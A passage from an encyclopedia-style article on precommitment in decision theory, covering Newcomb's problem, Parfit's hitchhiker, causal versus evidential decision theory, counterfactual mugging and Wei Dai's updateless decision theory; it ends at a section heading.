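# Precommitment in Newcomb-like problems and updateless decision theory

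## Why would a rational agent want to bind itself in advance?

Precommitment is a step an agent takes before a choice that fixes the choice or makes departing from it costly. A general who burns the bridges behind an army precommits to fighting, and a saver who opens an account with withdrawal penalties precommits to leaving the money alone. Agents usually precommit to guard against weakness of will or to make a threat or promise credible. Decision theorists found another reason in Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice or on another agent that reasons the same way. In these problems, even an agent with constant preferences and perfect self-control can gain a great deal by precommitting early enough.

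Eliezer Yudkowsky, Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai, writers associated with LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, concluded from these cases that a sound theory of choice would make binding unnecessary. Anyone who followed it would act the way they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) is an attempt to build such a theory, and functional decision theory (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is closely related. Their opponents mostly grant that binding is beneficial but deny that anything follows about how an unbound agent should choose.

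### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already studied the agent, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted one-boxing, and left.

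| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb-like problems usually assume, without stating it, that the agent cares only about the money from this one round, values every dollar equally, and has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the last condition matters more than it seems to, because any thinking the agent does before the prediction is made might causally influence it.

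The case for two-boxing is an argument from dominance. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Nothing the agent does now can change what box B contains, so two-boxing leaves the agent $1,000 better off either way.

The case for one-boxing starts from what the agent should expect to find, given each choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
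- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works the same sums and presents the puzzle as a clash between maximizing expected utility and the principle of dominance. The description is common but a little misleading, since both camps maximize expected utility and disagree only about which probabilities belong in the calculation. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, brings this out with a single formula. For an act *a*, with *w* ranging over the ways the world might be,

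EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) × u(*w*)

where u(*w*) is the value the agent places on *w*, and cr(*w* : *a*) is a blank that each theory fills in differently.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills the blank with the agent's confidence in *w* given that it does *a*. An EDT agent therefore picks the act that has the highest expected utility given the news that the agent has done it. Taking only box B is strong evidence that the box is full, so the agent compares the two sums above and one-boxes.

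Causal decision theory (CDT) weights the utility of each outcome *w* by the agent's confidence that *w* would come about if it were to do *a*. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Let *p* be its confidence that box B is full. Its act has no effect on the box's contents, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth more whatever *p* is, so the agent two-boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes CDT, which tracks whether an act is efficacious, from evidential decision theory (EDT), which tracks whether it is auspicious.

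With these prizes, the two theories recommend different choices whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the problem does not require 99% accuracy. Neal uses this to argue that one could stage the problem with real people and present-day methods.

### What the binding is worth

Now suppose a CDT agent hears about the game before the predictor has examined the agent, and someone offers it a device that will make it take one box. The agent knows that without the device it will two-box, and that the predictor will very probably foresee this, so it expects $11,000. With the device it expects $990,000, assuming the predictor is equally accurate about agents with and without the device. It should therefore be willing to pay up to the difference, $979,000, for the device.

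This calculation is purely causal, since installing the device happens before the prediction and helps to cause it. A CDT agent takes such effects into account. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it "uncontroversial" that anyone able to commit at this point should do so.

If the agent is offered the same device an hour after the prediction, it will pay nothing for it, and would pay up to $1,000 to avoid it. The contents of box B are now fixed, so the device could only make the agent give up $1,000. The agent's preferences and its opinion of the predictor are the same as before. The only relevant change is that it can no longer causally affect the prediction. CDT therefore lacks dynamic consistency, the property of choosing, when the time comes, what one would earlier have chosen for that moment. The standard term for the earlier standpoint is *ex ante*,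 "from beforehand". *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses it to describe the mismatch between the *ex ante* optimal policy, which is one-boxing, and what CDT recommends.

A CDT agent is selective about binding itself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes from earlier writers a comparison between Newcomb's problem and a world where smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a deadly cancer. Smokers in this world die of cancer far more often than others. A CDT agent would readily accept a device that made it one-box, because being the sort of agent that one-boxes causes the box to be full. It would refuse a device that made it give up smoking, even one that took effect before the cancer had spread, because being the sort of agent that abstains has no effect on the lesion.

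Schwarz describes binding in this sense as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making any decision. On his view, the agent with the device one-boxes but never rationally *decides* to, so a causal decision theorist can recommend the device and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational choice for anyone who is free to choose.

An EDT agent has no use for the device in Newcomb's problem, since it one-boxes anyway. But it would want to bind itself in a case about a stranded traveller, so the wish for binding is not peculiar to CDT.

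### Parfit's hitchhiker

The original hitchhiker problem comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight and that he promises the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward for a lift home. He cannot pay until he gets there, he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he would not pay. He knows this and cannot hide it from the stranger, so he spends the night in the desert. Parfit adds that resolving now to keep the promise would not help, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do.

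Yudkowsky and Soares raise the stakes and attach numbers. The traveller is dying, and death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The price of the lift is $1,000, due from a cash machine in the city, and the driver has no way to enforce payment. She does detect lies with 99% accuracy. This leaves open how often she mistakes an honest promise for a lie. Suppose the rate is also 1%, and count a free ride to the city as zero:

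- An agent that would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- An agent that would refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Being a payer is worth $979,010 more than being a refuser, so a refuser should pay up to that amount to become a payer before the driver arrives. The assumption about the driver's errors has little effect on this figure, which would be $989,000 if she never doubted an honest promise.

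Yet neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent will pay after reaching the city. Yudkowsky's reference page on the problem, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, explains each agent's reasoning. The CDT agent reasons that nothing it does in the city can put it back in the desert, so paying achieves nothing. The EDT agent reasons that it can already see it is in the city. Learning that it would pay would have been good news an hour ago, when the rescue was in doubt, but now it would only mean being $1,000 poorer. Each agent can predict this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave both behind.

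EDT doesn't help here because the agent observes the outcome of the prediction before it acts. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem when box B is made of glass and the predictor fills it if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An EDT agent facing a full glass box takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, so it will usually find box B empty. Either agent, if it knew about the problem in advance, would bind itself to leave the $1,000 behind whenever it saw a full box. That would raise its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, again a gain of $979,010. (The extra $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and the agent, finding box B empty, is free to take the $1,000.) Meacham also points out that an EDT agent that can bind itself will do so before it sees what the boxes hold.

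The hitchhiker case also seems less contrived, because the predictor is a driver who wants her money and reads faces well, rather than an alien running experiments. Parfit did not think the case refuted the self-interested view of rationality he was examining. He argued that, on that view, the traveller has most reason to make himself trustworthy if he can, and that the view does not fail on its own terms merely because someone who never acts against his own interest fares badly.

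### Yudkowsky's 2008 essay

Yudkowsky thought such a verdict was too lenient on the theory. His *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) opens with a version in which the predictor is a superintelligence called Omega that has been right on all 100 observed occasions. He describes two-boxing as the dominant consensus in modern decision theory. Its lead among philosophers in general is smaller than that suggests. A 2020 survey, reported in the article *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, found 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one.

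Yudkowsky starts from a claim that causal decision theorists already accept, that anyone who can precommit to taking one box before Omega examines them should do so. He then applies it to his own field, self-modifying AI. A program that can rewrite its own code can precommit easily, without contracts or hostages. So if someone builds an AI that two-boxes, it will rewrite itself to one-box as soon as it considers in advance that it might meet Omega.

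*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) qualifies Yudkowsky's claim with the example of a blackmailer who steals a copy of an agent's original source code and studies it to decide whether an attack would be profitable. The agent can rewrite itself after the theft but before the attack. It would do well to become an agent that never gives in, but according to CDT, rewriting itself now cannot affect what the blackmailer learns from the old code, so it doesn't. A CDT agent protects itself only against predictions that the rewrite can still influence. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds only if the AI thinks of Omega and rewrites itself before the predictor obtains its code.

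An agent that expects to meet a Newcomb-like problem, but does not know its exact form, cannot simply install the rule "take one box". It would have to give itself a general disposition that tends to earn high rewards across problems of this type. Yudkowsky says that such a disposition can be specified formally. A formal specification of how to choose well in every such problem would itself be a decision theory, and an agent that used it from the start would not need to rewrite itself.

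Schwarz objects to the idea of a disposition that does well in general. In his Newcomb's Revenge scenario, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take *two* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Which disposition pays better depends on which demon one is likelier to meet, and Schwarz sees no reason to think Newcomb's demon is more common. One of his readers replied that in everyday life many people extend trust to those they judge trustworthy, while revengeful demons are very rare. The reply is plausible, but it makes the advantage of one-boxing an empirical matter rather than a purely logical one.

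Most of the essay is about motive, and its main maxim is that rational agents should win. Yudkowsky means literally that we should see which agents end up with the most money, work out what they have in common, and only then decide what to call reasonable. In his view, an agent that predictably loses while following the approved procedure has the wrong procedure. He rejects the charge that Omega merely rewards irrationality, because Omega responds to the predicted choice and not to the reasoning behind it. He also changes the prizes so that readers are less likely to answer out of habit. Box A now holds a serum with a 20% chance of saving one's dying daughter, and box B might hold one with a 95% chance. He asks whether the dominance argument would still feel like a good reason to take both.

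Yudkowsky's other maxim is that a rational agent should never be in the position of "envying someone else's mere choices". He is responding to the causal decision theorist James Joyce, who imagined a conversation between Rachel, a two-boxer, and Irene, a one-boxer. Rachel admits that she would be richer if she were Irene's type, but denies that this counts against her choice. She says that she wishes she had been given Irene's options, and that given her own, she was right to take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky replies that it would make sense to envy a person's genes if Omega gave out money for genes, but Irene differed from Rachel only in making a choice that Rachel was also free to make.

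The essay does not settle the central question, which is the moment from which an agent's options should be counted. Joyce's Rachel counts hers from when she stands before the boxes and the million is either there or not. Yudkowsky counts them from when the predictor makes the prediction. Each can claim to be winning by their own count, so the instruction to win cannot help us choose between them. That everyone would precommit shows that one-boxing is better when judged from the earlier moment, which causal decision theorists had never denied.

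The essay also does not contain the theory it advertises. Yudkowsky acknowledges the common complaint that it is easy to argue for one-boxing but hard to develop coherent mathematics that yields one-boxing without giving absurd answers elsewhere. He writes that he has worked out such a theory but shelved the write-up, which was turning into a small book. He also concedes that his criticism of CDT is not decisive. In a note added in 2015, he points to the book-length account he had since written of what he called timeless decision theory, and to Dai's updateless decision theory, which he says does better still.

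## Does wanting to bind itself show that a decision theory is faulty?

Defenders and critics of CDT agree that a CDT agent would pay for a binding device before Newcomb's predictor examines the agent. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) tries to use this agreement to argue against CDT. The argument needs a further premise, because people who reason well often pay to bind themselves. A builder, for example, may post a bond to gain a client's trust. Yudkowsky therefore looks for a way to tell when paying for a commitment is a sign of bad reasoning.

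### Sophisticated and resolute choosers

The philosopher Edward McClennen studied agents that expect their preferences to change. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees the change and takes steps to stop its later self from acting on it, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and keeps to it without being restrained. McClennen argued that resolute choosers do better because they don't have to spend resources on restraining themselves.

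The Allais paradox, known to economists since the 1950s, shows how people can come to want to bind themselves. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yet each option in the second pair is just a 34% chance of getting the matching option in the first. Suppose a lottery at noon provides that 34% chance, and a switch, now set to the certain $2,400, determines what a winner gets at 12:05. Before noon, people with these preferences will pay a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If they win the lottery, they will pay another penny to move it back. A sophisticated chooser would pay someone to lock the switch on the gamble, whereas a resolute one would move it there once and leave it.

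Yudkowsky adds that it is better still to choose in a way that gives the same answer before and after noon, so that no resolve is needed. An agent that chooses this way is dynamically consistent, unlike people with Allais preferences. He wants to show that a CDT agent looking for a way to bind itself is dynamically inconsistent too.

### The same-outcome test

Some agents that pay for a commitment clearly do not have a faulty decision theory. McClennen described a game in which one player, Row, either trusts the other player, Column, or plays safe, and Column then either honours the trust or abuses it. If Row trusts and Column honours, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. If Row trusts and Column abuses, they get 1 and 4. If Row plays safe, Column gets 1 by honouring and 2 by abusing. Column does better by abusing whatever Row does, so Row plays safe and both end up with 2. Column would willingly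 pay 0.2 for a commitment to honour trust, since that would leave 2.8 instead of 2. Column is paying to change what Row does, which a private resolution might not achieve because Row may have no way of seeing it.

Yudkowsky's test is meant to separate this case from the Allais case. If agents who perform an act at a fixed time get the same outcome whether they decided on it early or late, then deciding early has no advantage, and an agent that pays to do so is dynamically inconsistent. Column may well not be inconsistent by this test, because a commitment that Row can check gets a different outcome from a last-minute decision. But Newcomb's predictor foresees unbound choices as reliably as bound ones. An agent that bound itself last week to take one box expects $990,000, and so does an agent that decides in front of the boxes to take one. By this test, the CDT agent is dynamically inconsistent,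 because it pays to bind itself when other one-boxers expect the same amount without paying.

EDT fails the test too, in a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Each subject in a clinical trial drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal odds, and then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. One soda causes an unconscious desire for chocolate, and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000 after the trial, whatever they eat. Everyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda.

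An EDT agent standing in front of the ice cream treats its choice as evidence about which soda it drank:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

Before anyone assigns the sodas, a commitment to either flavour is no evidence about which one the agent will get:

- Commit to chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- Commit to vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

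The agent would therefore pay up to $1,000 to commit itself to vanilla, although it will choose chocolate if left free. For a given soda, eating vanilla earns the same money whether the agent commits to it early or chooses it later, so paying to commit is inconsistent. A CDT agent avoids this inconsistency because it eats vanilla with or without a commitment, since the flavour has no effect on which soda it was given.

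Defenders of EDT often answer cases like this with the "tickle defence": an agent that can feel its own urges learns nothing more about their cause by acting on them. Yudkowsky rules out this reply by stipulating that agents cannot detect the desires by introspection. It is then unclear how such a desire could sway an agent that chooses by calculation, though he finds it plausible that people would rationalize choosing whichever flavour they already wanted. The tickle defence also has a drawback, because its proponents believe that it leads EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

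Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla. The sample is small, but the combination of one box and vanilla is interesting because neither CDT nor EDT recommends it, even though both kinds of agent would commit to it in advance.

Yudkowsky also uses the soda example to argue that EDT and CDT should be held to the same standard. An EDT agent could object that its early and late decisions differ because they carry different news. If we reject that objection because the outcome is the same, he says, we should also reject the CDT agent's objection that its early and late decisions have different effects.

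### Reflective consistency and fair problems

Yudkowsky then makes a broader criticism, based on reflective consistency. A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if its user would not wish to exchange it for another. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, since it wishes that its future self would choose by a different procedure. He thinks there is little room to dispute that CDT fails this broader criterion, because a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would rather have a procedure that takes one box. The exception is an agent that values its way of thinking for its own sake, above any amount of money, but he regards its consistency as trivial.

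Calling a decision theory faulty whenever an agent that follows it would want to bind itself is too broad. In the Alphabetical Box problem, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A mind-reading superintelligence will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks the box that comes first in the alphabet *because* it comes first. Picking box A in order to save her does not count. A parent who maximizes expected utility and can edit its own code would therefore make itself choose alphabetically on this one occasion. Nobody would conclude from this that weighing consequences is a mistake, even though the agent wants a different decision procedure.

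The criterion can also be too lenient. Yudkowsky remarks in a footnote that an agent that always took the alphabetically first option would be content with its procedure, because no decision theory's name comes before "alphabetical".

His repair is to count only fair problems, in which payoffs depend on what the agent chooses or would choose, and not on the reasoning behind the choice. He calls them "decision-determined" and defines them by their mechanism. At each step, the rules that fix the payoff may refer to no property of the agent except the type of choice it makes in some decision that it really does face in the problem. The Alphabetical Box breaks this rule. Newcomb's problem satisfies it, since the mechanism consults the agent's choice twice, once when the predictor fills the box and again when the agent takes its pick. (Nozick's original version does not quite qualify, because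 his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone she expects to decide by tossing a coin.)

A correlation between acts and payoffs does not by itself make a problem fair. In Yudkowsky's variant of the smoking case, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses. Abstainers do better on average, but their advantage comes from their genes. A carrier who chews gum may wish for different genes without wanting to change how they make decisions.

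Causal decision theorists can propose a narrower standard of fairness, under which payoffs may depend only on acts the agent has actually performed. Yudkowsky grants that in such problems a CDT agent never needs to bind itself and no other agent can outperform it. He also admits that the standard sounds just, because agents aren't held responsible for what others expect them to do. The dispute about fairness is over whether payoffs may also depend on a prediction of the agent's choice.

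Yudkowsky and Soares later described a problem as fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This excludes Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, where the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different game. They concede that they cannot yet state the idea precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while other agents may win. The punishment depends only on how agents act, yet it seems unfair to FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no principled way to construct an equivalent test for other theories.

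### The causal theorist's answers

A CDT agent that wants to bind itself has not reversed any of its preferences. It prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing, throughout. Committing to one box before the prediction gives up $1,000 but causes the predictor to fill the box, while choosing one box after the prediction only gives up the $1,000. Wanting to do the first and not the second is no more inconsistent than wanting to send in an application before the deadline but not after it. This defense isn't available to people with Allais preferences, because nobody else reacts to when they decide.

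Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives a formal standard that favors CDT over EDT. If an agent will only gain information between now and later, the value it assigns to an act now should equal the value it expects to assign to that act later. He tests this with a small Newcomb's problem in which one box holds $1, the other holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is 90% reliable. An EDT agent values taking only the second box at $9 and taking both at $2. But it knows that after looking inside, whatever it sees, it will value taking both at $1 more than taking only the second. A CDT agent values taking both at $1 more before and after looking.

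This verdict is the opposite of Yudkowsky's, but both can be right, because Arntzenius compares two moments after the boxes have been filled, whereas Yudkowsky compares a moment before the prediction with one after it.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave a different answer, which explains why one-boxers get rich. If a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, they wrote, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Meacham finds this unsatisfying because, although it lets a causal theorist explain the one-boxer's wealth without contradiction, it gives nobody else a reason to accept the explanation. Yudkowsky's answer, from 2008, is that the predictor responds only to the choice.

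Joyce's Rachel, who wishes she had the one-boxer Irene's options but does not endorse Irene's choice, has a better defence. Her type was already fixed when the predictor studied her, and she can no more change what it was then than she can change her genes. Leaving the $1,000 behind would not change the amount in the other box. Yudkowsky replies that she was as free as Irene to take one box. This does not refute her, because she wishes she had been the one-boxing type when the predictor studied her, and taking one box now would not cause that.

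The philosopher Simon Burgess accepts the inconsistency over time as rational, and Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce told them the same in 2015. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses, and they do not think a theory is a strong candidate for that role if it recommends that its users abandon it as soon as possible. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "rational". Burgess can say that CDT evaluates acts, that rewriting oneself and taking two boxes are separate acts, and that CDT evaluates both correctly.

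Yudkowsky's parity argument does not refute these answers. A causal theorist has a reason to care about differences in effects but not differences in news, which is that people deliberate in order to bring things about. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his test comes close to assuming what is in dispute, and he does not press it further until he has discussed fairness.

Outcomes alone cannot settle the question either. Most chocolate-eaters in the soda trial become millionaires and most vanilla-eaters do not, so anyone who copied the choice that goes with the most money would eat chocolate. To avoid this, Yudkowsky has to ask whether the million depends on the subject's type of choice or only on the soda. His case against CDT therefore rests on treating the reward for a predicted choice as an outcome of the choice itself. Those who accept that will regard the wish for a binding device as a sign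 of a fault, while those who do not will regard it as a sensible response to a predictor whom one can still influence.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Letting a CDT agent rewrite itself may not settle the dispute, because what it becomes can depend on when it gets the chance. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent about to play a game against its own copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the copying, the agent does best to rewrite itself as a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it refuses, because it now regards the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. Both then defect.

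A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will generally choose to do, from then on, whatever looks best judged by what it could cause at the time of the rewrite. Suppose it rewrites itself at noon. One predictor scanned its code at eleven, another scans it at half past twelve, and both fill their boxes at one o'clock. Even if the two games are otherwise identical, the agent will take one box from the second predictor, expecting $990,000, and both boxes from the first, expecting $11,000, because the rewrite can influence only the later scan. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* points out that no later rewrite can influence a predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth.

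In Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, a blackmailer who has stolen an agent's source code threatens to do $150 million in damage unless the agent pays $100 million. A CDT agent may be certain that the version of it in the blackmailer's analysis would turn down a rewrite that made it refuse to pay. It then expects to be blackmailed whatever it does. Since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying, it would spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

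The rewritten agent has no obvious reason to change again, because it goes on judging everything from the same moment. It therefore seems to have the stability that CDT lacked, but it still loses to every predictor who got her information before noon. A critic who thinks this agent is defective has to argue from the size of those losses, because the agent doesn't seem to want a different procedure. A causal theorist will answer that the noon cut-off was not arbitrary, since the agent could not have done anything earlier.

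### Is the inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that some perfectly rational agents do badly only because they cannot bind themselves. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within an hour. She likes apple, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more never changes whether the total is finite or infinite. So if she is sure that each choice has no influence on later ones, she should take every piece, and she is expelled. If she could bind herself, she could take the first million pieces and stop.

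To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others say and clearly should recommend taking piece 37. The same is true of every other adviser, so Eve is expelled even though no adviser made a mistake. They conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also reject a separate rule of rationality for whole sequences of choices, because people only ever face one decision at a time.

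Meacham draws from this the general principle that bad results do not count against a theory if they occur only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He shows that causal theorists should be wary of this principle, because it does not excuse CDT when the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. In that case, a CDT agent ends up poor even if it can bind itself. The principle does excuse EDT in one of the best examples against EDT.

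Arntzenius's example is a series of bets on games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, 90% of which the Yankees win. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she is an EDT agent, she always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet has the larger win and the smaller loss. After ten games she can expect to be down $7, while a CDT agent can expect to be up $7. But she would have bound herself in advance to bet on the Yankees if she could, so the principle would excuse her.

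Meacham then rejects the principle itself. The power to bind herself gives Eve extra options and so puts her in a different problem, and a theory's good advice in one problem does not justify its advice in another. He compares this defence to excusing a theory's failures because they would disappear if the agent could act on the toss of an unpredictable coin.

The losses can also occur with finitely many choices. In another of his cases, a traveller stands halfway between Aleppo and Damascus, an hour from each, with five hours of daylight left. Weeks ago, a reliable forecast was made of which city he would go to, and Death is waiting there. If he is still outside at nightfall, jackals will give him a worse death. If he follows CDT, each step towards one city makes him more confident that Death is there, so he keeps turning round and wastes four hours. He would gladly bind himself to keep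 walking to one city because, like Ulysses, he wants protection from his own changes of mind. He cannot say that he is doing it to influence a predictor, since the commitment would not change where Death is waiting.

Causal theorists disagree about how serious such instability is. Arntzenius considers it a real problem and modifies CDT to remove it. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce defends the theory against related cases, arguing that critics have the agent choose before it has processed all it could learn about what its acts would cause.

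Meacham does allow a weaker excuse, that a bad result doesn't count against any particular rule if *no* rule could avoid it without binding. But he can construct a rule that avoids it. His "committal" decision theory ranks complete strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem, by their expected utility according to the agent's *initial* beliefs and desires. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its current problem. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing willpower or an earlier promise. Eve would follow a strategy that stops after finitely many pieces.

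Meacham admits that the rule also has awkward results. It requires an alcoholic who enjoys the company at a bar to go there and not drink, even if he knows he will probably give in once he arrives. Meacham therefore treats the losses of CDT and EDT agents as evidence against those theories, to be weighed with other considerations, and not as refutations. He also leaves open whether "initial" refers to the beliefs the agent actually started life with or to those it should have had before it had any evidence.

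## What should an agent do if it never had the chance to commit?

Binding devices help only those who get one in time. Vladimir Nesov removed that possibility with a game he published in March 2009, under the title *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, who is honest and predicts people reliably, appears and says that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, the two kinds of agent could expect:

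- An agent that would pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- An agent that would refuse: $0

Now that the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return.

An agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused Omega. Refusing would then cost more than paying, so even a CDT agent would pay. But Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the toss, when such a contract could only guarantee the loss of $100. Nesov also rules out two other reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it cannot pay in the hope of winning a later round. And the coin is deterministic, so an agent that believes in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics cannot argue that paying enriches another version of itself in a branch where the coin landed heads.

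LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay when Omega asks, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, the dispute is only about what agents should do if they did not precommit.

The mugging is a harder test than Parfit's hitchhiker. In the hitchhiker problem, almost all the travellers who reach the city are payers, because the driver leaves refusers in the desert. In the mugging, payers and refusers see tails equally often, and when they do, the refusers end up $100 richer. The decision theorist Abram Demski distinguished two kinds of problem in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). In some, an agent that chooses from an earlier point of view does better in its actual situation. In others, such as the mugging, the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes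 in, so the case for paying depends on the probabilities the agent started with.

One of Nesov's readers suggested a more everyday version. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left, and a man buys one for $100 on behalf of a neighbour who is out. It loses, and he asks the neighbour for his $100 back. Several readers thought the neighbour should pay, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when the man bought it. Others pointed out that the neighbour has a friendship to protect, which is the kind of reason Nesov excluded.

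### Dai's algorithm

In August 2009, Wei Dai proposed a decision procedure that pays Omega without any prior commitment. In his essay *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string X that records all its memories and sensory data. It must return its decision as a string Y.

To compare Y with an alternative, the algorithm works out what would follow mathematically if S returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S with that input would receive Y, and so would a program that calls some other piece of code equivalent to S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program its universe is, so it has a list of programs it cares about, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and a utility function over the ways the whole list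 might run. Let E stand for one complete set of execution histories, one for each program. The algorithm returns the Y with the highest value of

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where P_Y(E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X. Dai assigns the job of estimating these probabilities to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he leaves unspecified because he regards reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. He also leaves open how to translate what people care about into preferences over programs.

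The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because it omits the step of updating on X. A Bayesian agent discards the worlds that X rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent keeps all the worlds at their original probabilities and uses X only to identify which calls to S will return its output.

Dai writes the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. He reverses the roles of heads and tails, so Omega asks for money on heads.

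| Output of S on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that discarded the tails column on seeing heads would compare losing $0 with losing $100 and refuse to pay. Dai's agent counts both columns, because on tails Omega works out what S would return on the input "heads" and pays accordingly. Even if Omega is imperfect, paying is better whenever its accuracy exceeds 50.5%, assuming it is equally accurate about payers and refusers.

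An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence as a learner would. Dai shows this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. As someone draws the balls out one by one, the agent states the probability that the next will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. It cares equally about every possible order of draws. The answer it gives after seeing a red first ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. It therefore maximizes its average score over all the orders by answering 4/9, which is also what a Bayesian would get by updating. After two reds, both would answer 3/8.

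The two methods agree about the urn because the agent's answer to one history of draws doesn't affect runs where that history doesn't occur, but they disagree about the mugging because what the agent would do on heads affects the outcome on tails.

### From outputs to policies

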